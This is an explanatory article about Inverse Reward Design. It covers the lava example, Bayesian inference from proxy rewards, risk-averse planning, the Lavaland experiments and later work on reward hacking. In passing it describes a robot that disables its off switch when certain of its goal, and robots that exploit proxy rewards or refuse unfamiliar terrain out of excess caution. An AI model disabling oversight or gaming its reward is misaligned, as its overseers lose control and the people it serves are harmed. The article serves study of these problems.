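# Inverse Reward Design and Its Lava Example

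## What goes wrong when the robot meets lava?

Inverse Reward Design (IRD) is a method for making an artificial agent cautious in situations its designer never thought about. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed it in the 2017 conference paper *Inverse Reward Design*. An agent here is any system that picks its own actions, whether a robot or a piece of software. Designers commonly steer an agent with a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world or whole courses of action. The agent then tries to get the highest score it can. Writing a good reward function is hard, and the paper opens with a short story that shows why.

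Alice, an engineer, is building a robot called Rob to navigate outdoors. She wants it to reach a target quickly, and she would rather it kept to dirt paths than drove over grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target fast and staying off the grass. She tests it on that kind of terrain, sees Rob behave well, and deploys the robot. Rob then comes across lava, which *Inverse Reward Design* says was chosen "for dramatic effect". Alice's reward function gives Rob no reason to avoid the lava, so it may well drive straight in.

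The arithmetic behind this is simple. The paper scores a path by its features, which are measured properties such as the number of grass squares the path crosses. Each feature has a weight, the value Alice puts on one unit of it, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the path, φ(ξ) is the list of its feature counts and w is the list of weights. As a made-up example, suppose Alice gives 20 points for reaching the target and takes off 1 point for each square of dirt, because time matters, and 3 for each square of grass. She has never thought about lava, so its weight is 0. If anyone had asked her, she would have taken off 100 points for each square of lava.

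| Where | Path to the target | Score under Alice's rule | Score under what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 12 dirt | 8 | 8 |
| No lava | 4 dirt, 3 grass | 7 | 7 |
| Lava | 12 dirt | 8 | 8 |
| Lava | 4 dirt, 3 lava | 16 | −284 |

The proxy reward is the rule Alice wrote down. The true reward is the scoring that would express what she wants in every situation, including those she never considered. In the training environment, where she chose and checked her rule, the two agree on every path because no path crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. Alice could have set that weight at 0, −100 or +50 and the robot would have driven the same way. The two rewards differ only in the test environment, where the robot goes to work afterwards. A literal agent, one that maximises the proxy as written, takes the shortcut across the lava there because it scores 16 and the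 alternative scores 8. It would do the same if the proxy gave lava a weight of −2 a square, since the shortcut would still score 10.

Hadfield-Menell retold the story in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. In this version, the dirt paths run through a park, and the designers fail to realise that the robot will go to all fifty American states, including Hawaii. This makes the mistake look more ordinary, because the rule was good for parks and the designers were wrong only about where the robot would end up. Hadfield-Menell also described how a training environment might come about in practice. A company that makes household robots builds a giant warehouse, furnishes it to resemble the range of homes it expects, and has its engineers adjust the rewards until the robot behaves well there. In this example, lava stands for anything the robot might encounter that was missing from the warehouse.

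The situation a designer fails to anticipate can be an ordinary one. In the abstract for their conference talk, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use driving as their example instead of lava. The designer chooses a reward with clean roads in mind, and on snowy roads the same reward leads to driving too fast. Even a designer who had thought hard about speed could make this mistake, because snow changes how much a given speed should be penalized.

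### With and without a lava detector

The paper contains two versions of the lava problem, and they differ in what the robot can perceive.

In the simple version, Rob can recognise lava. He has a feature for it, just as he has one for grass, but Alice never gave the lava feature a meaningful weight. The table above describes this case, as does the caption to the paper's opening illustration, where Alice leaves lava out of her specification. "Inverse Reward Design" calls this set-up unrealistic, because it assumes that someone built a lava detector into a robot that nobody expected to meet lava.

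In the main text's version of the story, Alice trains a classifier, a program that sorts sensor readings into categories, and defines her reward on those categories rather than on a ready-made list of terrain types. She has no category for lava. Lava readings resemble nothing in the training data, but the classifier still assigns them a category, so both the label and the reward based on it are arbitrary. In one of the paper's tests, a target square was worth +1, a dirt square +0.1 and a grass square −0.2. Under such a scheme, a patch of lava would get one of those three values, depending on how the classifier labeled it. Rob would be mildly reluctant to cross lava labeled "grass", would treat lava labeled "dirt" as a path, and would head for lava labeled "target".

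This second version is harder to repair. In the simple case, a colleague who mentions volcanoes can fix the problem by changing one number. The realistic case has no such number, so Alice would have to collect examples of lava and retrain the classifier. Rereading her rule wouldn't alert her to the problem, because it covers targets, dirt and grass, which are all she expects the robot to meet.

In the 2017 text, Rob drives "to its demise", which makes the example less clear. A robot that melts halfway never reaches the target, so if Rob could foresee the melting, the proxy reward alone would keep it out of the lava. Its mistake would then come from not knowing physics, and would have little to do with what Alice wants. Filan drew this distinction in the interview and offered a clearer case, in which the robot crosses the lava unharmed but comes out so hot that people who touch it burn their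 hands. Hadfield-Menell accepted the change. In this version, Rob may predict everything about the crossing correctly and still go, because its reward leaves out this kind of harm.

### Why a good optimiser drives in

The part of Rob that searches for the best path worked correctly in both versions of the story, finding the route with the highest score. Neither a malfunction nor a sinister motive is needed to explain why Rob went into the lava. A less capable planner might have missed the shortcut and avoided the lava by luck.

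In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of how machine learning systems might cause accidents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write that if a designer specifies the wrong objective, maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More training on the same rule makes Rob better at following it but doesn't correct the rule.

Hadfield-Menell's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the IRD work, builds on the same distinction. Some failures happen because an algorithm did not perform as its makers promised. The dissertation's example is the fatal crashes of cars running Tesla's Autopilot, which better computer vision could make rarer. Others happen because the system pursued a faulty objective effectively, as when a recommendation system that maximises engagement promotes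 polarising or addictive material. Progress in AI does not fix the second kind of failure and may well make it more harmful, because people use more capable systems where mistakes matter more, and such systems are also better at exploiting any gap between the stated goal and the intended one. The dissertation adds that none of this exploitation is "done maliciously". The system never observes the true goal, so it cannot detect the gap or aim for it.

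Even in the realistic version, the fault goes back to what Alice left out. The classifier has only three labels, none of which is right for lava, however good it becomes at telling dirt from grass. Somebody would first have had to think of lava as a fourth category. A sceptic could still call the classifier a broken part and group Rob with the crashed cars. Better perception would certainly help, and Amodei and colleagues list trouble with unfamiliar inputs separately from trouble with wrong objectives. On either view, the planner that acts on the label works correctly.

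### Where the story comes from

The paper traces this worry back to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold but didn't exclude his food or his family. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, had already used Midas in the same way. When Russell received more than $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute described avoiding Midas's mistake as one of the centre's aims.

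What happens to Rob is called a negative side effect, a term from Amodei and colleagues. They imagine a robot whose reward covers only moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because a reward function that depends on only one part of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest. A designer who worries about the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list in advance everything else that would need a penalty, such as lava.

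One remedy they sketched was to make the agent uncertain about its reward function. This uncertainty was generic. The agent would assume that a random change is more likely to be bad than good, because the world is already arranged more or less as people like it, and so it would have a reason to leave things alone. They noted one difficulty, which was deciding what baseline the agent should measure a change against.

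Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, who wrote the lava paper with Smitha Milli, were already working on uncertainty of this kind at Berkeley. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward is the score for both players, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot can do well only by finding out what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it.

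The same four then applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot in this game can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to press the switch. A robot that is certain what its action is worth gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the human sometimes errs. An uncertain robot can learn from the human's decision. A sensible person presses the switch when the action would do harm, so an uncertain robot that shares the person's goals does better to leave the switch working. The argument depends on the human being reasonably competent. The paper gives the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), again found that a robot without uncertainty will disable the switch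 when the human is imperfectly rational.

Russell made these results part of a wider programme in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* summarises the programme in three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the book alongside the Berkeley papers, places *Inverse Reward Design* under the third principle, since writing down a reward function is itself human behaviour.

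If Rob ought to be uncertain about what Alice wants, the next question is how uncertain it should be, and about what. A robot that doubted everything equally would hesitate over dirt and grass, where Alice's instructions are sound, and would have no more reason to hesitate at lava than at grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that being uncertain is "only half the battle"; the robot also needs the right kind of uncertainty. They proposed basing that uncertainty on the environment for which Alice designed the reward, and treating the reward as evidence of what she wanted there. Rob should then mostly trust the reward when choosing between dirt and grass, which she tested, but stay uncertain about lava.

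## How can an agent treat its reward function as evidence?

Alice wrote her reward function to make Rob drive well on dirt and grass, and IRD starts from that purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to choose a particular proxy to the extent that it produces behaviour that earns high true reward in the training environment. The assumption covers only that environment, so it gives Rob no reason to expect the proxy to work anywhere else.

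The word "inverse" refers to a problem that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied in 2010. They asked how a designer who knows the true goal should choose a reward function for an agent, and observed that an agent with limited abilities may do better with a reward that differs from that goal. IRD treats the designer as the limited party instead, and has the agent infer the true reward from the proxy the designer wrote. The agent starts with the proxy, the training environment, the true rewards it considers possible, the proxies the designer could have written, and a model of how a robot behaves under each of those proxies. From these it calculates a probability for each possible true reward.

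### A model of a fallible designer

The paper turns its assumption into a formula:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice writes down, w* is the true list and M̃ is the training environment. The right-hand side is based on the path ξ that a robot given w̃ would drive through M̃, scored with the true weights. E is the average over the paths the robot might take, since the model allows for a robot that usually, but not always, finds the best one. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the results for all the possible proxies still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

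β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she is equally likely to write any proxy regardless of what she wants, so Rob can learn nothing from her choice. If β is very large, she almost certainly picks the best proxy available. In between, she makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones. "Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that this is a simple model of human error that doesn't account for systematically biased designers.

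Rob has w̃ and needs w*, so it has to turn the formula round. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability Rob gives to the weights w before looking at the proxy. φ̃ is the average list of feature counts that the proxy produces in training. Z̃(w) is the normalising constant from the first formula. It is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ is the list of feature counts that each proxy would produce. Its value depends on w, so Rob cannot leave it out.

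### What Rob learns about grass and lava

To illustrate the formula, suppose the training environment has two routes to the target. Rob already has the value of dirt, −1 per square, and assigns equal probability to grass being worth −3 or 0 per square.

| Training route | Score if grass is −3 | Score if grass is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dirt | −6 | −6 |
| 2 dirt, 2 grass | −8 | −2 |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose Alice chooses between two proxies, one for each route, Rob follows the chosen proxy exactly, and β is 1. Alice writes the proxy that sends Rob along the 6 dirt squares. If grass is worth −3, the probability that she chooses this proxy is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 88%. If grass is worth 0, it is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻²), or about 1.8%. Since the two grass values were equally likely beforehand, the probability that grass is worth −3 rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.018), or about 98%. If Rob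 assumes Alice chooses less reliably, with β = 0.5, it rises only to 86%.

The route Alice chose has no grass and scores −6 under both hypotheses, so all the evidence comes from the route she rejected, which enters the likelihood through the normalising constant. If grass carried no penalty, Alice would have lost 4 points by keeping Rob on the dirt, and a competent designer rarely does that.

If we add lava, it might be worth −10, 0 or +10 a square, with a probability of one third each. Neither training route crosses any lava, so Alice was equally likely to write her proxy in all three cases. The probabilities therefore stay at one third each, whatever number her proxy gives lava.

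The paper compares IRD to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which a listener interprets a sentence by considering what else the speaker might have said. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, although it doesn't strictly mean that, because a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so. Later researchers modelled this with a literal listener, a speaker who picks words with that listener in mind, and a second listener who reasons about the speaker's choice. Alice corresponds to the speaker, the literal agent to the first listener, and an IRD agent to the second.

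Hadfield-Menell told Filan that someone who receives a goal should consider the circumstances in which the person who set it expected them to act. For a robot, those circumstances might be the setting in which engineers tested it, which they can record, or the setting the designer imagined, which is much harder to determine. Hadfield-Menell also acknowledged that the model leaves some information unused, because designers do not choose test settings at random and their choice is evidence of what they care about.

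### Two ways around an impossible sum

A real designer can choose from infinitely many proxies, and Z̃(w) sums over all of them. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how a robot with that proxy would drive. Rob would then have to repeat the sum for each true reward it considers. The paper offers two approximations.

One is to sample. Rob draws a limited number of weight lists at random, works out the feature counts φᵢ that each produces in training, and adds up those terms only:

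Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φᵢ)

The first term is for the case where w is the true reward and Alice wrote it down as her proxy. (The 2017 paper omits the exponential from this term, and Hadfield-Menell restores it in the dissertation.) Including the term helped in practice, probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials and no path scores higher under w than the one planned using w. Rob computes each φᵢ only once, but it needs a new plan for each w it tests.

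The other approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an agent watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. Instead of adding up over all proxies, Rob adds up over all the paths it could drive in training:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This amounts to treating the proxy as a set of demonstrations. Rob works out how it would drive in training under Alice's proxy, then reasons as if an expert had demonstrated that driving β times. The better Alice is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations her proxy counts as. In the example above, with one proxy for each route and β at 1, the approximation gives the same 98% as the exact sum.

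The dissertation argues that a proxy is useful even if it gives the robot no more information than some demonstrations would, because people often can't give those demonstrations. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motors directly, so a human "demonstration" usually consists of points for the arm to pass through, and software fills in the movement between them. Writing a reward lets a person specify a complicated behaviour without performing it. The same model can also use several proxies at once. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about one true reward.

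### Why the average leads into the lava

Rob now has a posterior and has to pick a route. In the test environment, it can drive over 6 squares of dirt or take a shortcut over 2 squares of dirt and 2 of lava.

| Test route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dirt | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 dirt, 2 lava | −22 | −2 | 18 | −2 | −22 |

The usual advice in decision theory is to maximise expected value, the average weighted by probability. Rob would then cross the lava, because that route has an expected value of −2 and the route avoiding it has −6. Planning with the average of many possible reward functions is the same as planning with a single reward function, and in this one the value of lava is 0. Rob would therefore drive exactly like the literal agent, even though it had worked out that it has no information about lava.

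Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. Rob draws a set of weight lists from the posterior and looks for the path with the highest worst-case score across them. In the example, Rob stays on the dirt because that path's worst-case score is −6, compared with −22 for the alternative.

The rule has two versions. The whole-path version scores a route using the one hypothesis that gives the whole route its lowest total. The per-step version finds the worst reward for each square separately and adds up the results. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice, and Rob's two hypotheses are that lava is worth −10 and ice +10, or the reverse. The whole-path version scores the route 0, because the two squares cancel out under either hypothesis. The per-step version counts −10 for each square and scores the route −20, although no single hypothesis makes both squares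 bad. The per-step version is more cautious, and it also did better in the paper's preliminary trials.

### Worst compared with what?

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that it took a long time to find out why. The trouble lay in a quantity that the evidence cannot settle. Suppose Rob's samples also differ in how much they award for reaching the target, and the sample with lava at −10 happens to award 30 points more than the others. Every route reaches the target, so under that hypothesis every route gains 30 points. No preference between routes changes, and neither does the probability of Alice's proxy, because the extra points cancel out between the top and bottom of the fraction. A sampling procedure can therefore wander to any such number. The worst-case planner is sensitive to it all the same:

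| Test route, with the extra 30 | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dirt | 24 | −6 | −6 | 4 | −6 |
| 2 dirt, 2 lava | 8 | −2 | 18 | 8 | −2 |

Rob now chooses the lava, because its worst case is −2 and the alternative's is −6. The hypothesis that should make Rob cautious now gives every option a high reward, so it no longer determines the worst case. An agent that maximises the average doesn't have this problem, since both averages rise by 10 and keep their order.

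The solution is to score each route relative to a reference point. If Rob subtracts the 6-dirt route's score under each hypothesis, that route always gets 0, and the lava route gets −16, +4 and +24, with or without the extra 30. The worst case is then 0 for the dirt route and −16 for the lava route, so Rob stays on the dirt. In general, the planner picks the path ξ with the highest minimum of wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ over the hypotheses i, where cᵢ is the reference point's score under the weights wᵢ.

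The paper tries three reference points. The first is the robot's starting state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when its estimates vary widely. The second is the average feature counts from training, which makes it fall back on paths like those it would have driven there. The 6-dirt route is this reference point in the example, and the paper's early trials favoured this choice. The third compares a path with all the others the robot could take, by setting cᵢ to the logarithm of the sum of exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) over those paths. This value is usually close to the best score available under wᵢ, so the comparison roughly measures how much the robot loses by not taking the best path.

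These options can lead to opposite decisions. If Rob compares each route with all other paths, the worst case for the lava route is still about −16, but the worst case for the dirt route is about −24, the reward Rob misses if lava is worth +10, so Rob would drive into the lava. Bayesian inference does not determine which reference point is right. Hadfield-Menell drew the same conclusion in the interview, saying that if a system is to do something different when it doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case". With IRD, Alice doesn't have to foresee lava, but she still has to choose how Rob behaves when it meets something she didn't foresee.

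### The pot of gold

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) acknowledges that a robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid lava, but will also avoid a giant pot of gold. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell imagined a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to its goal. Until someone tells Rob which is which, the carpet and the lava look equally promising. If the strange squares in the example are worth +10, Rob gives up 24 points by going around them.

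Filan made the case for expected value, and Hadfield-Menell replied that the fault lies partly in the prior. The paper used a symmetrical bell curve, out of what Hadfield-Menell called laziness, but a prior ought to reflect that some mistakes are catastrophic or irreversible. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more likely would not be enough if extremely good ones became more likely too, so the prior has to be lopsided. In the worked example, replacing the −10 for lava with −40 lowers lava's average value from 0 to −10 a square. Planning by expected value then also keeps Rob on the dirt, which scores −6 against −22 for crossing the lava. On this view, worst-case planning is a convenient substitute for a prior that nobody has worked out in detail. That defence is reasonable where disasters are much larger than windfalls, but weak otherwise.

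Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, press the second point. They cite the lava paper as an example of excessive caution, with a robot that refuses to cross a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. A self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, they argue, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to fear. Even a car can overdo it, by never merging onto a busy highway. Their method lets the user set the balance, by maximising

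λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (average score over the worst cases)

with λ somewhere between 0 and 1. If "the worst cases" means the worst third, Rob crosses the lava only when λ is above 0.8. The method can work from an IRD posterior, but somebody still has to choose λ, and the right choice depends on how bad the unforeseen thing might be.

A robot that compares itself with a familiar way of behaving does not have to copy it everywhere. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) makes this point about robots that learn from a human demonstrator. The robot hedges by imitating the person where it is unsure what a state is worth, but where it is confident, it can visit good states more often than the person did and bad ones less often. Rob could likewise take a shorter dirt path that training never offered, though it would still leave the gold where it was.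 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to such cases, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea.

### Is an interpreting robot predictable?

Filan raised a different worry, which is that an agent may be hard to predict if it interprets its orders. Such an agent is more like Google's search engine, which tries to work out what the user meant, than like Emacs, a text editor that displays exactly what the user types. Filan finds Emacs much easier to predict, and would like powerful AI systems to be predictable too.

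Hadfield-Menell answered that Emacs is predictable partly because it does so much less, and that in the complicated settings where people want to use AI, "often predictable means predictably bad". Rob's first trip to Hawaii fits that description. He also argued that risk-averse IRD has a predictable part, the reference point, where the designer decides in advance what the robot falls back on.

Companies that write instructions for language models face the same choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that clear rules offer transparency and predictability but often fail to anticipate every situation, and it favours judgment that can adapt to new ones. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, says the company wants its models to use good judgment where instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to what people intend. Neither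 document describes a calculation like Rob's, but both companies accept some loss of predictability because their instructions may not cover every situation.

Filan's objection is still partly right. To predict what an IRD robot will do, an observer needs to know its training environment, prior and reference point as well as its reward function. For a robot that takes its reward function literally, the observer needs only that function, but must still work out which path scores highest in a place the designer never imagined, and Alice's trouble began because she had not done that.

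## Does the method keep robots out of lava?

IRD usually keeps robots out of lava in simple simulations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in Lavaland, a grid world of dirt, grass, target and lava squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, lava replaced 5% of the squares, leaving 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The program that generated the maps tended to put squares of the same kind next to each other, forming patches of terrain.

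Three robots drove through the test maps. One was a literal agent, and the other two used IRD with risk-averse planning, each with a different one of the two approximations (sampling proxies and adding up over paths).

The researchers counted the share of runs in which a robot touched at least one lava square. A robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score on this measure, and a long detour counts the same as a short one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much time or reward the IRD robots gave up by being careful.

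### Four versions of the problem

In the first test, the robot had a working lava detector, but nothing in the training maps had set it off. The IRD robot therefore treated the proxy's lava weight as unreliable and went around the lava.

The second test gave the robot two terrain sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed on lava, where one indicated a target and the other indicated grass. The proxy used only the sensor that indicated a target. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, the proxy scores lava at 1, and a literal agent will drive to lava that is closer than the real target. But a reward based on the other sensor would have produced the same driving in training, and it scores lava at −0.2. The worst case for lava is therefore −0.2, while a real target is worth 1 on either sensor, so the IRD robot drives to the real target. This test was a simple model of reward hacking,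 in which two things that went together in training, such as points and winning in a racing game, later no longer do.

In the other two tests, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of ready-made terrain features. The numbers varied at random around averages that depended on the terrain. Lava had its own averages, which the designer had never seen. She assigned a value to each familiar terrain, and the researchers tried two ways of turning those values into a reward. In the third test, they used linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain to find the 50 weights that best reproduced the values. In the fourth, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and gave each label the designer's value for that terrain.

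IRD reduced contact with lava in the first two tests, and results were broadly similar for the regression reward. The classifier test was much harder for every robot, including the literal agent. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without giving percentages.

The literal agent did worse because a single lava square labelled "target" could lead it into lava. In a hypothetical case where each lava square had a 10% chance of getting that label, a map with ten lava squares would contain at least one false target about 65% of the time.

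IRD had a different problem, because its candidates for the true reward were weighted sums of the 50 numbers, while the proxy depended on the labels. A classifier draws sharp boundaries between categories, which a weighted sum generally can't copy. The robot had to find weights that reproduced the driving in training and work out how much they could vary without changing that driving. The regression reward made finding the weights much easier, because it was already a weighted sum of the same numbers.

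This is an awkward result for the paper, because the classifier test is the closest to its opening story.

### Choosing the planner

Before the main experiment, the researchers compared six versions of the risk-averse planner, combining the two ways of finding the worst case (per step or over the whole path) with the three reference points. Finding the worst case per step made the largest difference.

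Inverse Reward Design suggests that this was partly a side effect of its approximations. The robot considers only a limited set of sampled reward functions. The per-step planner avoids lava if any of them makes lava bad. The whole-path planner judges the entire route by one reward function, so that function must capture the worst case for every kind of terrain at once. A small set may not contain such a function. The per-step planner's extra caution may therefore have made up for imperfect inference.

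Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the training average worked best as a reference point because the training and test maps were similar, so a robot could usually find a path like those it had driven before. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation. Lava covered only 5% of squares, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the robot would do if lava blocked every route.

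The researchers made this comparison on the same set-ups as the first two tests, the lava detector and the two sensors, so they had already picked a planner that did well on them. The regression and classifier tests are therefore a fairer check.

### What the method needs

IRD can only find a true reward that is among its candidates, or close to one of them. The paper's candidates are all weighted sums, and the paper warns that they would probably fail if the robot perceived terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. In the paper's pictures, for example, the target is yellow, lava is red and grass is green. On a screen, yellow light is red plus green, so any weighted sum of the three colours gives the target lava's score plus grass's score. If lava and grass are both bad, the target must be worse than either. More inference won't find Alice's true reward, because it isn't among the candidates.

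The method is also slow because it has to plan repeatedly. This is manageable on a small grid, but "Inverse Reward Design" calls the planning a bottleneck and suggests using approximate planners to address it.

IRD also treats Alice's errors as independent of each other. The experiment couldn't test this assumption, because the researchers drew the proxy at random in the first two tests and set the values themselves in the other two. They left studies with human designers for later.

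### Rewards written by people

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* includes some of those studies. When designers change a reward to fix a robot's behavior in one environment, they often make its behavior worse in another, so the paper tested whether people do better when they write a separate reward for each environment.

Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set the reward weights for a grid world with five kinds of terrain. They could see the path the robot was supposed to take and had to find weights that produced it. They did this once with a separate reward for each of five environments, and once with a single reward for all five. In a second study, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm, whose reward depended on its distance from a table, a vase and a person's head and torso. In new environments, the researchers then measured regret, which is how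 much true reward the robot lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret.

The improvement might have come partly from the inference and partly from splitting up the work. To separate the two effects, the researchers also applied IRD to the single shared reward. This reduced regret in the grid world, though separate rewards still did better. IRD therefore helped with rewards that people had written, which the Lavaland experiment could not show.

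Another study, with 80 people, varied how many rewards would produce the right path in an environment. When many rewards worked, people finished sooner, but the robot's regret in new environments was higher. The designer's success in such an environment rules out few alternative rewards, so the robot learns little from it. In the extreme case of a map without lava, the robot learns nothing about the lava weight.

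Unlike Alice, the participants could see the correct path, so the studies measured how well people turn a known behaviour into numbers but didn't test whether they would overlook something. The robot also planned with the average of its posterior, the rule that led Rob into the lava in the earlier worked example.

### Asking the designer

A robot that doesn't know what Alice thinks of something could ask her. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this with a program that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the best choice is a $7 nonstop flight. The program chooses it using her reward, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights.

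Plain IRD learns from this only that the $7 flight is best. The active version asks Alice to compare two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she prefers the first. The program learns from her choice that avoiding the overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2, which it could not have learned from her best reward.

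The researchers tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a ten-by-ten grid containing 20 objects that the robot should approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, each offering a small random set of rewards, the method got better results in new environments than plain IRD. Choosing the most informative questions helped further. The method could also infer true rewards that depended on combinations of features, even though every reward it showed the designer was a simple weighted sum, which eases one of the limits of the 2017 version.

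A computer simulated the designer's answers using the same formula for human error that the robot used to interpret them. Real people may not fit that formula as well, and the paper leaves tests with real designers for future work.

The method doesn't solve the lava problem, as the paper acknowledges. If lava never appears in training, Alice has no basis for choosing between two rewards that differ only in their lava weight. Someone has to put lava, or a simulation of it, into an environment before she can choose between them. A designer could combine the two 2018 methods by asking about several environments at once and adding new ones as the robot comes across unfamiliar things. But the robot would still need to be careful the first time it encountered something unfamiliar, and the active version plans with the average of the posterior.

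### Attempts at larger problems

Rohin Shah said in 2021 that an attempt at Berkeley to scale IRD up "proved challenging to get working". Two papers from April 2026 address unreliable rewards with methods built for modern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Both methods keep some of IRD's caution but replace its inference with something that takes less computation.

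Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that the agent can fall back on. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy visits. Many rewards fit that description, and the agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. The mathematics reduces to maximising

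r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(D − P²)

P is the average proxy reward the new policy earns, on a scale where the reference policy earns 0. D measures how far the situations it visits differ from the reference policy's. If r is 1, the second term disappears and the agent takes the proxy literally. As r falls, the penalty for departing from familiar behaviour grows. For example, a new policy with P = 1 and D = 2 scores about 0.46 when r is 0.9, which beats the reference policy's 0. When r is 0.5, it scores about −0.37, so the agent does better by staying with the reference policy.

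This is close to risk-averse IRD with the training average as its reference point. Both methods consider a set of possible true rewards, plan for the worst case and measure gains against familiar behaviour. Liu and colleagues use no model of the designer and no posterior, so the agent doesn't have to work out how it would behave under thousands of other proxies, which was the slow part of IRD. But somebody has to supply r. The researchers tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for managing blood glucose.

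They tested the method on those two tasks, as well as a simulated pandemic, a grid world about watering tomatoes, and language model training. It had better worst-case results than ORPO, a 2025 method by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan. (Dragan also worked on IRD.) ORPO also penalises departures from the reference policy, but it relies on a single proxy.

In theory, the new method should stay well away from lava, because nothing limits how bad the true reward could be in a situation the reference policy never visits. In practice, the agent needs a neural network to estimate which situations are unfamiliar. The researchers found that ORPO still entered such situations because its network had too little training, and that more training reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar situations, but the researchers acknowledge that it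 may have missed some. They also excluded runs that entered unfamiliar situations, the cases most like Rob's, from the worst-case scores and separately reported how often such runs occurred.

A second version of the method assumes, like IRD, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This makes the worst case easier to interpret, because a designer can see which weights cause it. But this version did worse than the general one when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

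Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a warning sign. The agent keeps several separate estimates of what each action is worth, and it also receives ratings from several annotators. It then divides the average estimate by a number that grows as the estimates or the ratings disagree:

score = average value / (1 + λ × disagreement)

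A larger λ makes the agent more sceptical. Singha tested the method in grid worlds where traps give 4 points and the goal gives 10, even though the designer wants the agent to avoid the traps. The table compares the method's results over the final 100 episodes on a ten-by-ten grid with those of a standard learning method and three that are more conservative.

| Method | Average reward | Trap visits |
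|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-learning | 165.87 | 4,289.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 169.03 | 4,366.6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 166.35 | 4,301.1 |
| Trust region policy optimisation | 168.72 | 4,359.0 |
| Uncertainty-aware discounting | 1.23 | 274.0 |

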